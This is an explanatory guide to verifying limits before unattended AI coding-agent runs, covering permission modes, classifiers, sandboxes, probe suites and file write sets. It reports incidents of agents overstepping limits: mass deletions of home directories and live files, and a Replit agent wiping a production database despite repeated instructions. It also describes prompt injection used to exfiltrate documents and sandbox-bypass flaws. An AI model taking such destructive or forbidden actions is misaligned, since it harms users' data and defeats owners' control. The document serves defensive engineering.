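# Checks before an unattended AI coding-agent run: writable paths, identities, network reach and recoverability

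## Unattended coding-agent runs and why limits are checked beforehand

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work by running commands on a computer. It reads and edits files, runs tests, takes in the error messages and tries again. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. Until recently, a person usually sat at the screen and approved each step. Many users now hand over a long job and walk away. For example, the self-driving company Nuro has agents work on research code overnight and return changes for engineers to review in the morning, according to a customer note in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

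In an unattended run, an agent executes commands for a long time with no person approving or watching each one. If a command deletes the wrong directory, the owner may not find out until hours later. The extent of the damage depends on conditions set at the start: which files the agent could change, whose logins it could use, what it could reach over the network, and whether good copies existed somewhere else. Launch checks verify these conditions before the agent runs its first command.

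### From the model to the shell

The model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, does everything else. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as the software layer that gives a model its tools, memory, sandboxes, permission boundaries and execution loop so that it can carry out a long task.

In each turn of that loop, the harness sends the model the task, the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model returns a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments, such as the shell tool with the command `npm test`. The harness checks the call against its permission settings and may send it to a person or a second model for review. If the call passes, the harness starts a shell (the program that executes typed commands) and gives it the command. The output goes back to the model, and the next turn begins.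 A long run can repeat this loop many hundreds of times.

An operating system grants rights to accounts, and a new process normally gets the rights of the account that launched it. A shell started by the harness can therefore change any file its user can change, read the access tokens in that user's configuration files and use any logins that are still open. The operating system cannot distinguish a command written by a model from one written by a person.

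The Japanese trade publication @IT, summarizing incidents collected by the software company Docker, also notes that agents work with their user's file permissions and inherit cloud credentials, build-system tokens and connections to production databases. In one case, from December 2025, a user asked Claude Code to tidy up the packages in an old repository. The task concerned one folder, but the account had rights to all of them, and the agent ran a recursive delete that covered the whole home directory. The user could not recover the data.

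### Prompts, a classifier, or neither

Harnesses try to catch such commands by deciding whether each call may run. Anthropic's *permission modes* describes the several ways Claude Code does this. For an unattended run, the last column of this table matters most.

| Mode | Who decides on a command | With nobody there to answer |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Manual | The user, at a prompt | In a scripted run, Claude Code denies calls that need approval unless a rule or hook approves them |
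| Auto | A second model, the classifier | Blocked actions stay blocked and the agent carries on |
| dontAsk | Rules the user wrote in advance | Claude Code denies whatever would have needed a prompt |
| bypassPermissions | Nobody, with a few exceptions | Nearly everything runs |

Users can also select the last mode with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag. A session's starting mode depends on the software version and how the user starts the session. In current versions, interactive sessions start in auto mode and scripted ones in Manual, so naming the mode at launch is safer than relying on the default.

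Auto mode is the mode built for long work, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it handles tool calls. File reads and searches pass without review, and so do edits inside the project directory, which people can inspect later through version control. Shell commands, web requests and operations on files elsewhere go to the classifier unless a narrow rule already allows them. The classifier's first stage is fast, gives only a yes or no, and is tuned to block when in doubt. A second stage reasons about the calls that the first flags.

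The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic's engineers removed the agent's explanations so that a persuasive rationale could not sway the verdict, and they removed the output of earlier commands because it might contain hostile text. They accepted that this also removes useful evidence. For example, if an agent asks to delete job "abc123", the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked that name up or made it up.

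After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, an interactive session goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic originally had a scripted run terminate at that point. Under the current rules, the blocked action does not run but the agent continues, so repeated blocks cannot be relied on to stop a run that has gone wrong.

### Containers, virtual machines and mounts

Isolation limits what a command can access once approval has allowed it to run. The lightest form is a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts a process and any processes it starts. A container gives a group of processes its own view of files and network but shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer and has its own kernel, so the separation is stronger.

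An agent in any of these environments needs access to the project, usually through a mount, which makes a directory from the host appear inside the container or virtual machine. If the mount is writable, deleting a file inside the environment also deletes it from the host. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns of this, and adds that an environment with any outgoing network access can leak whatever the agent can read.

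Sandboxes also differ in what they cover, so the word "sandboxed" in a setup guide means little unless the reader knows which processes are inside. Claude Code's built-in shell sandbox confines shell commands and their child processes, but the agent's file-editing tools and the helper programs that connect the agent to external services run outside the sandbox. Anthropic therefore calls the shell sandbox alone insufficient for fully unattended runs.

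### An instruction, a review and a limit

The owner of a run can try to keep the agent away from the production database in three ways. An instruction, such as "do not touch production" in the prompt, works only as far as the model follows it. In a per-action review, a person or a classifier examines each command and stops the ones that would alter production. The owner can also start the agent in an environment that holds no credential for the database. This is a limit, meaning a restriction that the operating system, the network or a service enforces whatever command the agent issues.

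It is easy to underestimate how instructions to an agent can fail. @IT reports that the software investor Jason Lemkin built a product with an agent from the coding platform Replit and told it eleven times, during a declared code freeze, not to make changes. The agent still wiped the production database, destroying more than 1,200 records, after reasoning that recreating the tables was the cleanest fix. There is no sign of malice, but the agent had access to the database and treated the instruction as one consideration among others.

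An instruction can also be lost during a long session. Auto mode's classifier treats "don't push" in the conversation as a reason to block pushes, but it rereads the conversation at every check. When the session outgrows the model's memory and the harness condenses older messages, that instruction may disappear. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who wants a hard guarantee.

Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, compared developers' written rules with the available controls. In 481 public CLAUDE.md files, which hold developers' standing instructions for Claude Code, a model classified 870 passages as security rules. Only about 4 to 16% of such rules had a matching built-in control, depending on how strictly a match is defined. For example, a deny rule can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that command, but no built-in control can enforce "Never commit secrets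 or tokens", because the controls match commands and paths and cannot inspect the contents of a commit. The percentages are rough because the files came from a ranked GitHub search and the extraction method caught about two thirds of the eligible rules. The share of rules actually in force was probably lower, since the percentages include controls that nobody may have switched on.

Deny rules are somewhere between a review and a limit. Claude Code applies them in every mode without using a model to evaluate the command, but a rule that matches a command's wording can miss a different command with the same effect. Anthropic likewise says that its own check on destructive deletions "doesn't replace an operating-system control such as sandboxing".

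### How well does review work?

The largest published test comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment rather than on their own projects. The testers knew that this was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never caused anything dangerous to run.

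The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers did worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17% of commands early on and about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts, while the rate for auto mode's classifier stayed flat. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved. Testers refused only 6 that auto mode had let through, so putting a tired human behind the classifier would have added almost nothing. That leaves 110 commands, about one in ten, that got past both.

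Other evidence suggests why people review agents' actions so badly. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. Plans are easier to read than a stream of single commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of file damage by agents and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever the script contains. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when time was short.

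People can review agent actions better than Anthropic's result suggests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 participants without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Compared with rules written in advance, approving each action by hand stopped 20.1 percentage points more of the overreach, and automated review stopped 14.5 points more. Human approval therefore did at least as well as automated review in this setting. Reviewing 18 prompts about spending money or sending messages is much less work than reviewing hundreds of shell commands, which may explain most of the contrast with Anthropic's result.

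The 89% is a limited guide to unattended runs because Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands for the experiment, and real accidents tend to look more like ordinary work. The company was also testing its own product and published the results while making that product the default, though that is no reason to doubt the counts. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 actions from real sessions in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented, for example by treating "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a branch's history. The sample is small, and a standard 95% interval around the 17% runs from roughly 9 to 30%.

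A detection rate is also a poor guide to rare, severe errors. Each session in the experiment contained one planted command, and every miss counted equally. The experiment did not measure how often agents attempt such commands unprompted, how much damage a miss does, or whether misses cluster among the worst cases. A kind of disaster that occurs in one session in 10,000 would most likely not appear in 1,053 trials. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of a miss. If an agent made six dangerous attempts, each with an independent 11% chance of passing, the chance that at least one got through would be about 50%.

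Among sessions from real use that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of production-level severity that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and users chose their own mode, so the gap could partly reflect who uses each mode and for what work.

### Does auto mode make isolation optional?

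A decent classifier that developers leave on could well prevent more harm than a strict sandbox that they abandon. Anthropic points out that a sandbox needs configuring for each new capability, and that a task that needs the network or the host breaks the isolation. Developers who tire of this upkeep tend to switch the checks off altogether, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode.

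Anthropic's current documentation calls the classifier "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary". An isolation boundary therefore "still adds defense in depth for unattended runs", but "is not required the way it is for" sessions that skip permissions. A table on the same page still recommends a container, a virtual machine or a sandbox around the entire process as a starting point for unattended work, whether in auto mode or with permissions skipped. In the August announcement, Anthropic also advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

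In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but objects that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He worries more about prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic reported that none of 720 such attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, but Willison wants more independent confirmation before he considers the problem solved. For now, he prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

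Willison's argument is stronger for unattended runs. A classifier makes a harmful command less likely to run, but nobody is present to notice if it misses one, so limits on what a command can destroy matter more. The classifier is still worth leaving on because limits allow many actions that nobody asked for. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the task required.

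Limits have a weakness of their own, which is that people misconfigure them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that approving commands on the strength of a sandbox works only if the sandbox is set up correctly. A broken one can look exactly like a sound one until a command crosses it. Hence the case for testing each limit before launch with probes, small actions whose success or failure shows whether it holds, and for refusing to start when the answer to any of these questions is unsatisfactory or missing:

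1. Which files can any process in the run change or delete, once one has followed every link and mount?
2. Which identities can the agent use, and can any of them read or change live systems or real users' data?
3. Which networks and services can the agent's environment reach?
4. If the run destroyed everything within its reach, could the owner restore all that is of value, and from how recent a copy?

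## How a limit is verified rather than assumed

An owner may believe that an agent has no network access for any of three reasons: the settings file has a line forbidding it, an analysis of the settings or the code that enforces them found no gap, or a program in the environment tried to open a connection and failed. These checks can give different results, and only the failed connection is evidence about the environment the agent will use.

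A flaw in Claude Code shows that a documented limit may not be enforced. Claude Code's shell sandbox uses an open-source package called sandbox-runtime, whose `allowedDomains` setting lists the internet domains that commands may contact. The documentation said that an empty list meant no network access. In *allowedDomains*, a user reports leaving the list empty and finding that commands could connect to any server on the internet. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, states that the package did not properly enforce its network sandbox when the settings named no permitted domain. *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, from Luxembourg's incident response centre, CIRCL, lists every version before 0.0.16 as affected.

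The settings file was correct, so a careful reviewer would have approved it, as would a tool that compared it with the documentation. The error was in the code that turned the setting into a restriction. A single attempt to contact an outside server would have exposed it. INCIBE gives the flaw a severity score of only 1.8 out of 10, but it removed the entire network limit for anyone relying on the empty list, the strictest setting, during an unattended run.

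Status displays can mislead in the same way. Apache Magpie's agents handle unpublished vulnerability reports, and the installation in its *Secure agent setup* guide includes a status line that reads the settings file to show whether the sandbox is on. This helps a user notice a session started without the sandbox, but the status line would have looked normal throughout the `allowedDomains` flaw. The guide therefore ends with a separate step to verify that the installation "actually denies what it claims to".

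### What static analysis adds

Static analysis examines settings or source code without running anything. Apache Magpie uses a simple form of it. Its settings let a few commands run outside the sandbox because they need the network and the user's login. A tool called sandbox-lint checks that any of these commands that make changes still require a person's confirmation. A check like this takes almost no effort and catches a bad edit to the settings file every time.

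More ambitious tools analyse the code that enforces the limits. *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (Blain, 2026) describes COBALT, which searches C and C++ source code for the kinds of arithmetic errors that attackers exploit. It picks out risky calculations, translates each into a formula and passes it to Z3, a program that either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist.

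In one of the paper's examples, a program reserves memory for *n* items of 16 bytes each and stores the total as a 32-bit number, which cannot exceed 2³² − 1. Larger totals wrap around to smaller values. Z3 finds that for *n* = 572,662,302 the stored total is 572,662,240 bytes, much less than the items need, so the program would write past the end of its memory. If the code first rejects any *n* above 2²⁸ − 1, the total can be at most 2³² − 16, and Z3 proves that no overflow is possible. Unlike a set of test actions, the proof covers all 268 million permitted values without trying any of them.

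The proof applies only to the formula, though. Blain acknowledges that the formulas omit surrounding code and compiler behaviour, so a reported error may be unreachable in the full program. COBALT looks for only a few classes of error, and Blain did not measure how often it raises false alarms. The paper takes its title from Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that escaped a test sandbox in April 2026, but Blain had no access to that sandbox's code and treats any connection between the escape and this kind of error as unverified. Readers can run the short Z3 listings printed in the paper. COBALT's implementation is available only on request, and the code for the paper's other three components (VERDICT, DIRECTIVE-4 and SENTINEL) is in private repositories.

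COBALT would not have found the `allowedDomains` flaw, which was a logic error in a package for JavaScript developers. A different analysis might have, but only if someone had thought of the right property to analyse. Attempting a connection can reveal such a flaw without the tester having to guess where the mistake is.

### Boundary-Bench's pre-flight suite

The most complete published example of testing before launch is Boundary-Bench, a benchmark introduced in *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026). It measures how security restrictions affect the performance of coding agents. These measurements are valid only if the restrictions are in force, so the software tests the restrictions in every sandbox before the agent starts.

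Under the software's strictest policy, the agent runs as an ordinary user who cannot regain administrator rights. Most of the disk is read-only, and network traffic must pass through a proxy that permits 205 listed domains. After building a sandbox and applying these restrictions, the software runs three kinds of probe.

*Direct probes* attempt what the policy forbids in the most obvious way, and pass if the attempt fails. Each restriction produces a recognisable failure. For example, a write to a protected directory returns a read-only error, and the proxy refuses a request for an unlisted domain.

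*Adversarial probes* attempt forbidden actions by less direct routes, for example from a process that another process has started. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains why these matter for coding agents. A harness can inspect a command before running it but cannot control what the resulting program does, whereas an operating-system restriction still applies to that program. A direct probe alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of control because both would block it.

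*Enablement probes* attempt actions the agent should be able to perform, and pass if those actions succeed. They are easy to leave out because a failed probe looks like an inconvenience rather than a danger. But without them, an environment with no working network connection would pass every network test. If the same program can reach a permitted domain but not a forbidden one, the limit is a much more likely explanation than a fault. Enablement probes also catch restrictions that would stop the job in its first minute.

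After the probes run, the software deletes their scratch files and confirms that they are gone before the agent starts. The published comparison involved about 6,400 valid runs under restrictions (12 agents, 89 tasks, two restricted policies and three runs per combination), so testing every environment is practical with a script.

If a required probe fails, Boundary-Bench discards the sandbox, records an infrastructure error and builds a new sandbox, so that a broken environment doesn't count as a failure by the agent. Rebuilding also makes sense for someone with real work to protect. A forbidden action that succeeded has changed something, perhaps by leaving a stray file. One missing restriction also casts doubt on the others, since the same setup script applied them all. And an environment repaired by hand no longer matches the one the script will build next time.

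If a limit works only some of the time, a launcher that keeps replacing failed sandboxes will eventually build one that passes, and the owner will learn nothing about the fault. An unattended launcher should therefore log every failure and stop after one or two replacements.

The suite also tests only what the policy forbids. Boundary-Bench leaves almost the whole disk readable because its file restrictions are meant to prevent tampering, not to keep secrets, so a sandbox containing a forgotten password file would pass every probe. The owner has to decide what the agent must not be able to do before anyone can write a test for it.

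### OpenParallax's start-up self-test

OpenParallax, an open-source personal agent described in *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026), has a smaller test built in. The program splits its work between an agent process, which talks to the model, and an engine process, which carries out actions. The agent process is supposed to have no access to files and almost none to the network.

At every launch, before any call to the model, the agent process tries four things that should fail:

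- writing a file to the host machine
- reading a host file known to exist
- connecting to an unauthorised address
- getting at the engine process through the operating system's process directory.

If any of them succeeds, OpenParallax does not start. The results go to the engine, which keeps them in a log designed to reveal later alterations.

The test runs inside the process it is testing, so it certainly has the right account and restrictions. None of its four probes is an enablement probe, so it cannot distinguish a correct sandbox from a machine with no network connection. Shell commands run in the engine, not in the agent process, so the probes show that the model's side cannot act on its own but not what an approved shell command could delete. In most coding agents, the owner needs to know what such a command could delete, and testing that would require running the probes where the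 shell commands run.

Refusing to start a run when a check fails or cannot finish is called failing closed. Boundary-Bench applies the same rule to setup, so the run does not go ahead if a restriction cannot be put in place. Each probe in a launch script has three possible results (pass, fail and unknown), and only a pass should let the run continue. A timeout or a missing test program counts as unknown.

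OpenParallax itself does not apply this rule everywhere. One of its later defences is a classifier that the user has to download separately. If the program cannot find the classifier at start-up, it falls back to simpler pattern-matching and logs one warning. That may be reasonable when someone is at the keyboard, but in an unattended run nobody reads the warning until the work is over.

### Running probes as the agent and judging them from outside

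A probe run from the wrong account can give a false result in either direction. Boundary-Bench's firewall rule applies only to the agent's user, and the proxy runs under the administrator's account, so an administrator who tested the network by hand could connect freely and conclude that the limit was broken. It is more dangerous to test from an account with fewer rights than the agent's, because the tester will see refusals that the agent would not get.

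A probe's result may not apply to the agent if the two are launched differently. Apache Magpie supplies a wrapper that starts the harness without the cloud keys and access tokens that programs normally inherit from the user's shell. A probe started through the wrapper would find none of these credentials, but if the owner then started the agent with the ordinary `claude` command out of habit, the agent would inherit them all. Mounts, command-line flags and software versions can also differ between test and launch. The simplest remedy is a single script that builds the environment, probes it as the agent's user and then starts the agent in it without rebuilding anything.

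Limits are harder to verify in Claude Code because it creates the sandbox itself, around each shell command. A probe in a start-up hook, which the harness runs automatically when a session begins, would test the wrong environment because Anthropic's documentation says that hooks run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. A better option is a short scripted session with the real settings, whose only task is to run the probe script through the shell tool. If the model declines to run the script, the result is unknown and the launch stops.

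A refused shell command does not show whether limits apply to the file tools and helper programs that run outside the shell sandbox, or to Claude Code's built-in web-fetching tool, which `allowedDomains` does not restrict. The owner can either test each of these separately or run the entire harness inside a container or virtual machine whose limits apply to all of them. NVIDIA's security team recommends confining everything the harness starts.

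A probe can also be refused for a reason other than the limit it is meant to test. Apache Magpie's settings contain both a rule against the download command `curl` and a network allowlist. If a probe asks the agent to run `curl` against a forbidden site, the rule may stop the command before it reaches the network, leaving the allowlist untested. File probes have a similar problem. On Linux, according to Apache Magpie, a command that tries to read a file hidden by the sandbox gets the error "No such file or directory", the same error a mistyped name would produce. The launcher should therefore first confirm from outside the sandbox that the target file exists.

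This is one reason to have a process outside the agent's environment judge the results. Another is that a program inside a container may write to a system directory without error, but the file exists only in the container's private storage. From inside, the limit looks broken even though the host is unchanged. A launcher on the host can put a worthless marker file outside the workspace, let the probe try to change it, and then compare the contents. To test network limits, the launcher can run a small server, confirm that it can reach the server itself, and then check whether the probe's connection arrives.

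The agent's own report is weaker evidence. Apache Magpie offers a guided check in which an agent inspects the installation and marks each item as passed or failed. This is useful during setup, when a person is there to read the details, but as the final gate before an unattended run it would depend on a model running every test and reporting the results accurately. Fokou avoids this when evaluating OpenParallax's defences by leaving the model out and sending harmful tool calls directly to the component that should block them. Launch probes benefit from the same approach, because if an agent chooses not to touch a forbidden file, the owner still does not know whether a limit would have stopped it.

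### What a passed probe proves

A limit is a claim about every possible route. "The agent cannot write outside the workspace" means that no command, program or helper process in the run can do so by any means. One successful forbidden write disproves the claim, however many other attempts failed. Failed attempts show only that those particular routes were closed when somebody tried them. (How long the result remains good depends on what changes afterwards, which is a matter for the launch checklist.)

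Testers probe the routes they think of, not a random sample of the routes an agent might take, and they are most likely to miss the same routes that the designer missed. They therefore cannot conclude from 100 failed attempts that at most a few per cent of routes are open.

Claude Code had a second network flaw that could let commands get past the network restrictions. According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*, it was present from October 2025 until a release at the end of March 2026. An ordinary connection test could well have passed throughout that period. Version checks help in such cases. Apache Magpie sets a minimum version of Claude Code and stops its verification if the installed one is older, which protects against known flaws that the probes do not exercise.

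How far a refusal generalises depends on what caused it. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open project for comparing sandboxes, grades the strength of each protection from 0 to 4. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the development-environment vendor Coder, explains the grades in more detail. The last column below is inferred from the definitions and is not part of the taxonomy.

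| Strength | How the protection works | What one refused probe suggests |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 0 | There is none | The refusal had some other cause |
| 1 | The process is asked to cooperate and can ignore the request | Programs that follow the convention are restricted |
| 2 | Software blocks the process, though an operator could reconfigure it | Similar requests will fail while the software and its settings stay sound |
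| 3 | The operating system's kernel applies a restriction that cannot be undone | Other processes under the same restriction will meet it too |
| 4 | The resource does not exist inside the sandbox | Every route to that resource is closed |

If a sandbox has no network device, one failed connection and a check that the device is absent are together good evidence that untried connections would also fail. If the only restriction is a proxy setting, which programs can ignore, the same failure is very weak evidence that a program that ignores the setting would be blocked.

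*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* gives each product a separate score for each of seven layers, including files, network and credentials, so a strong virtual machine cannot make up for exposed passwords. E2B, a service that runs agents in small virtual machines, gets 4 for separating the agent from the host but 1 for credentials, because the agent can read any secrets stored as environment variables. The taxonomy describes a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials as the most common setup, and calls it a false sense of security.

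The scores describe designs, however, and a bug can disable a well-designed limit. The taxonomy's score of 3 for Claude Code's network boundary fairly describes the mechanism, but a version with the `allowedDomains` flaw and an empty list would have provided no network limit. According to TechRadar's article, nearly all the scores come from documentation rather than hands-on tests, so they are the same kind of evidence as the settings file. The project does supply a probe that users can run on their own sandbox.

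Users should also verify limits after combining products. The taxonomy rates a combination by taking the higher score at each layer, which assumes that everything the agent runs passes through both products. If one product exempts a command from its sandbox, that product's score doesn't apply to the command.

A limit can work exactly as configured and still permit harm. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case in which the company's Cowork product allowed traffic only to approved domains, including Anthropic's own service. Hidden instructions in a file led the agent to upload the user's documents through that service to an attacker's account. Any direct test of the allowlist would have passed, because the destination was permitted. The owner needed to test whether private files could leave, but nobody had written that test.

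According to the same article, the standard virtual machines and kernel restrictions held up across Anthropic's products, while the failures came from components the company had built around them, including the proxy in the Cowork case. An owner with time for only a few extra probes should therefore test the home-made parts of the setup, such as a custom proxy or a new launch script.

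## Which files the agent can change

The effective write set is everything that any process in the run can change or delete, after the operating system has followed every link and mount. These processes include the agent's shell, the harness's own file tools, every helper program the harness starts, and any service on the machine that will act at the agent's request. Because the set combines the files that each of these can alter, a single unrestricted helper can undo the work of confining all the others.

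Before launch, the operator needs to confirm that the agent can change only files the operator is willing to lose. These include a fresh clone of a repository that also exists on a server and a folder of build output, but not a folder of photographs with no other copy. The operator has to list these files by hand, since no tool can work out what somebody would miss. A file also counts as lost if the agent changes it without anyone noticing, which can be worse than deletion because nobody looks for a good copy.

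### Current directory, workspace and readable files

The current directory determines where relative paths start, but it doesn't restrict which files a command can change. A command that names `tests/` acts on a folder inside the current directory, but one that names `/` or `~/` acts on the filesystem root or the home directory.

The declared workspace is the folder the operator names in the prompt or the settings. It limits the agent only if something enforces it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* lists a report that OpenAI's Codex app for Windows, running in Full Access mode, deleted more than 370 GB of files outside the project directory. At least eight other users reported the same behaviour. In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one of them describes asking the agent to remove unnecessary files from the project directory. The agent began deleting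 the C: drive instead, and the user noticed only when "permission denied" errors appeared. These are users' own accounts, but they agree that the project directory did not limit where the agent could delete files.

An agent can usually read far more files than it can change. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, commands in Claude Code's shell sandbox can by default write to the current directory and everything below it, but can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. Read and write access therefore need separate tests, because the agent may be able to read a file that it can't change or delete.

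### Home directories and parent folders

The home-directory deletion of December 2025 shows how little separates an ordinary cleanup from the loss of everything a user owns. According to Docker, a user called u/LovesWorkin reported it on Reddit's r/ClaudeAI forum on 8 December, under the title "Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac." The command was:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

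`rm -rf` deletes folders and their contents without a confirmation prompt. The command's first three targets were folders in the repository, as the user had intended. The shell replaced the fourth, `~/`, with the path of the home directory. The user lost the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, the application data for every program, and the keychain that stored their passwords. Losing the keychain also logged Claude Code out. Willison (2025) quoted the command the next day, along with Claude's explanation that the agent had included `~/` by accident.

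The story rests on the user's post and command log, and Docker retells it to sell a sandbox. But the mechanism is ordinary, and other users have reported similar incidents. In October 2025, the developer Mike Wolak reported that Claude Code had run a recursive delete from the root of the file system on his Ubuntu installation. The log filled with "permission denied" messages for system folders, while every file that his account owned disappeared. The deletion stopped where his account's permissions did, so it showed his effective write set. Wolak was not using the flag that skips permission prompts. In another report, from November 2025, Claude Code had mistakenly created a folder named `~`, and when it tried to remove that folder, the shell read the name as the home directory.

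Claude Code now prompts the user before running an `rm` command aimed at the home directory, even in the mode that skips nearly all other prompts. That helps when the deletion is visible in the command. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a case where the deletion was inside a test. The developer Sebastien Guillemot had asked for a script to tidy up temporary folders, and the agent tested whether the script would refuse to delete dangerous targets. The script correctly flagged the home directory as dangerous, but the test's cleanup step then deleted it, because the test used one variable name for both the target being checked and the folder to remove. Guillemot recovered most of the data from other places.

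Running the agent in a virtual machine or container that mounts only the project is more reliable, because it keeps the user's home directory out of the run altogether. Inside it, `~/` refers to the environment's own home directory, which holds nothing of value. However, Docker's sandboxes mount the workspace as writable by default, and Docker's *Workspace trust* confirms that deletions there reach the host. Docker therefore overstates the protection when it says that the same cleanup command would leave the host untouched because the owner can throw the sandbox away and start again. The sandbox would have saved the user's photographs and keychain, but not uncommitted work in the repository.

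The benefit also disappears if the owner mounts the home directory into the container, perhaps to give the agent access to configuration files. The directory may appear under a different name, such as `/host`. A command that cleaned up `/host` would then be as destructive as the one in December, even though a command containing `~/` would do no harm. The mount also exposes any secrets in the home directory.

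If an owner mounts `~/projects` because the task involves two repositories, the agent can also change every other repository in that folder. It is better to mount the two repositories separately, and to mount one of them read-only if the agent only needs to read it. In Docker's sandboxes, adding `:ro` to a path makes it read-only, and the virtual machine then blocks deletions there whatever command the agent tries.

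An agent working in a Git worktree can still damage the main repository's history. A worktree is a second working folder attached to an existing repository, and developers often give an agent one so that it cannot disturb their own files. The history stays in the main repository's `.git` folder, which Claude Code's sandbox makes writable so that commits work. The sandbox still protects the hooks and configuration there, but not the stored history. Docker's branch option has a similar limitation, and Docker calls it a convenience rather than a security boundary because the agent still mounts the full repository. A separate clone with its own `.git` folder avoids the problem.

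### Links and junctions

Several kinds of link can make a path inside the workspace refer to something outside it. A symbolic link is a small file that contains another path, which most programs follow automatically. A junction is a Windows folder that leads to another folder on the same computer. A hard link gives a file a second name, and the two names are equivalent.

In September 2026, Claude Code followed junctions out of a test copy and into a developer's live files. The developer described the incident in a post on Reddit's r/ClaudeAI that has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, links to the post and notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The figures below are the developer's.

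The developer had given the agent eleven repair jobs on software for analysing historical stock-option prices. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer told it to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten jobs went well. The last was to rebuild a test copy of the project, called the mirror. The existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first.

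The old mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions pointing into the live project. According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, the agent's Python script had a guard against following symbolic links, but the guard did not cover junctions. The script followed the junctions and emptied the live folders they pointed to. It recorded 55,550 deletions in 103 seconds. Subtracting the mirror's 7,332 files, which were meant to be deleted, leaves 48,218 from the live project.

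The script also deleted data from the project's local Git repository. Git stores compressed file contents in `.git/objects` and keeps a separate index of the files it tracks. The script deleted the stored contents, along with the records of branches and past changes. The index survived and still listed 7,221 paths, but the repository no longer had the data needed to rebuild those files. The developer had no up-to-date remote copy.

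The script reached the live files through the junctions, but it could delete them because the agent's account already had permission to do so. The live project was therefore in the effective write set before anybody created a junction. Claude Code's sandbox does not run on Windows itself, only on the Linux subsystem WSL2, and nothing else confined the script to the mirror. If the operating system had allowed writes only in the mirror's real location, the script could have followed all 614 junctions without deleting any live files. Running the job under an account with read-only rights to the live project would have had much the same effect.

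If nothing limits where the agent can write, an apparently local command can therefore follow a link and change files elsewhere that the account can write to. Links also show whether an existing limit applies to the name in the command or to the file the command reaches.

### Checking the file instead of its name

Commey (2026) argues in *Names Are Not Objects* that many published attacks on coding agents exploit the same gap, in which a check approves a name and a later step resolves that name to a different object. In one disclosed flaw, six coding assistants showed the name of a link in the project in their approval prompts but wrote to a file in the user's home directory, so even someone who read the prompt carefully would have approved the wrong file.

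Commey built a system for macOS called Zero-Trust Agent Cells, or ZTAC, to close this gap. The agent has no direct access to files. It sends every request to a separate program, the broker, which handles a file request in four steps:

1. The broker follows all the links in the path and refuses the request if the result lies outside the workspace.
2. It records the file's device and inode number, which together identify a file on disk whatever it is called.
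3. It applies its rules to the real location, so a rule protecting `.env`, a file that often holds passwords, also covers a link to `.env` with an innocent name.
4. It opens folders one at a time from the workspace down, refusing any link it meets, and before a read it compares the file's number with the recorded one. A write replaces a link at the destination instead of following it.

With object-bound file access, permission applies to the file that the broker checked, not to a name that could later refer to a different file. Hard links are still a problem because the broker cannot tell where a file's other names are. ZTAC therefore asks for approval before reading a hard-linked file and refuses to start any program while the workspace contains one.

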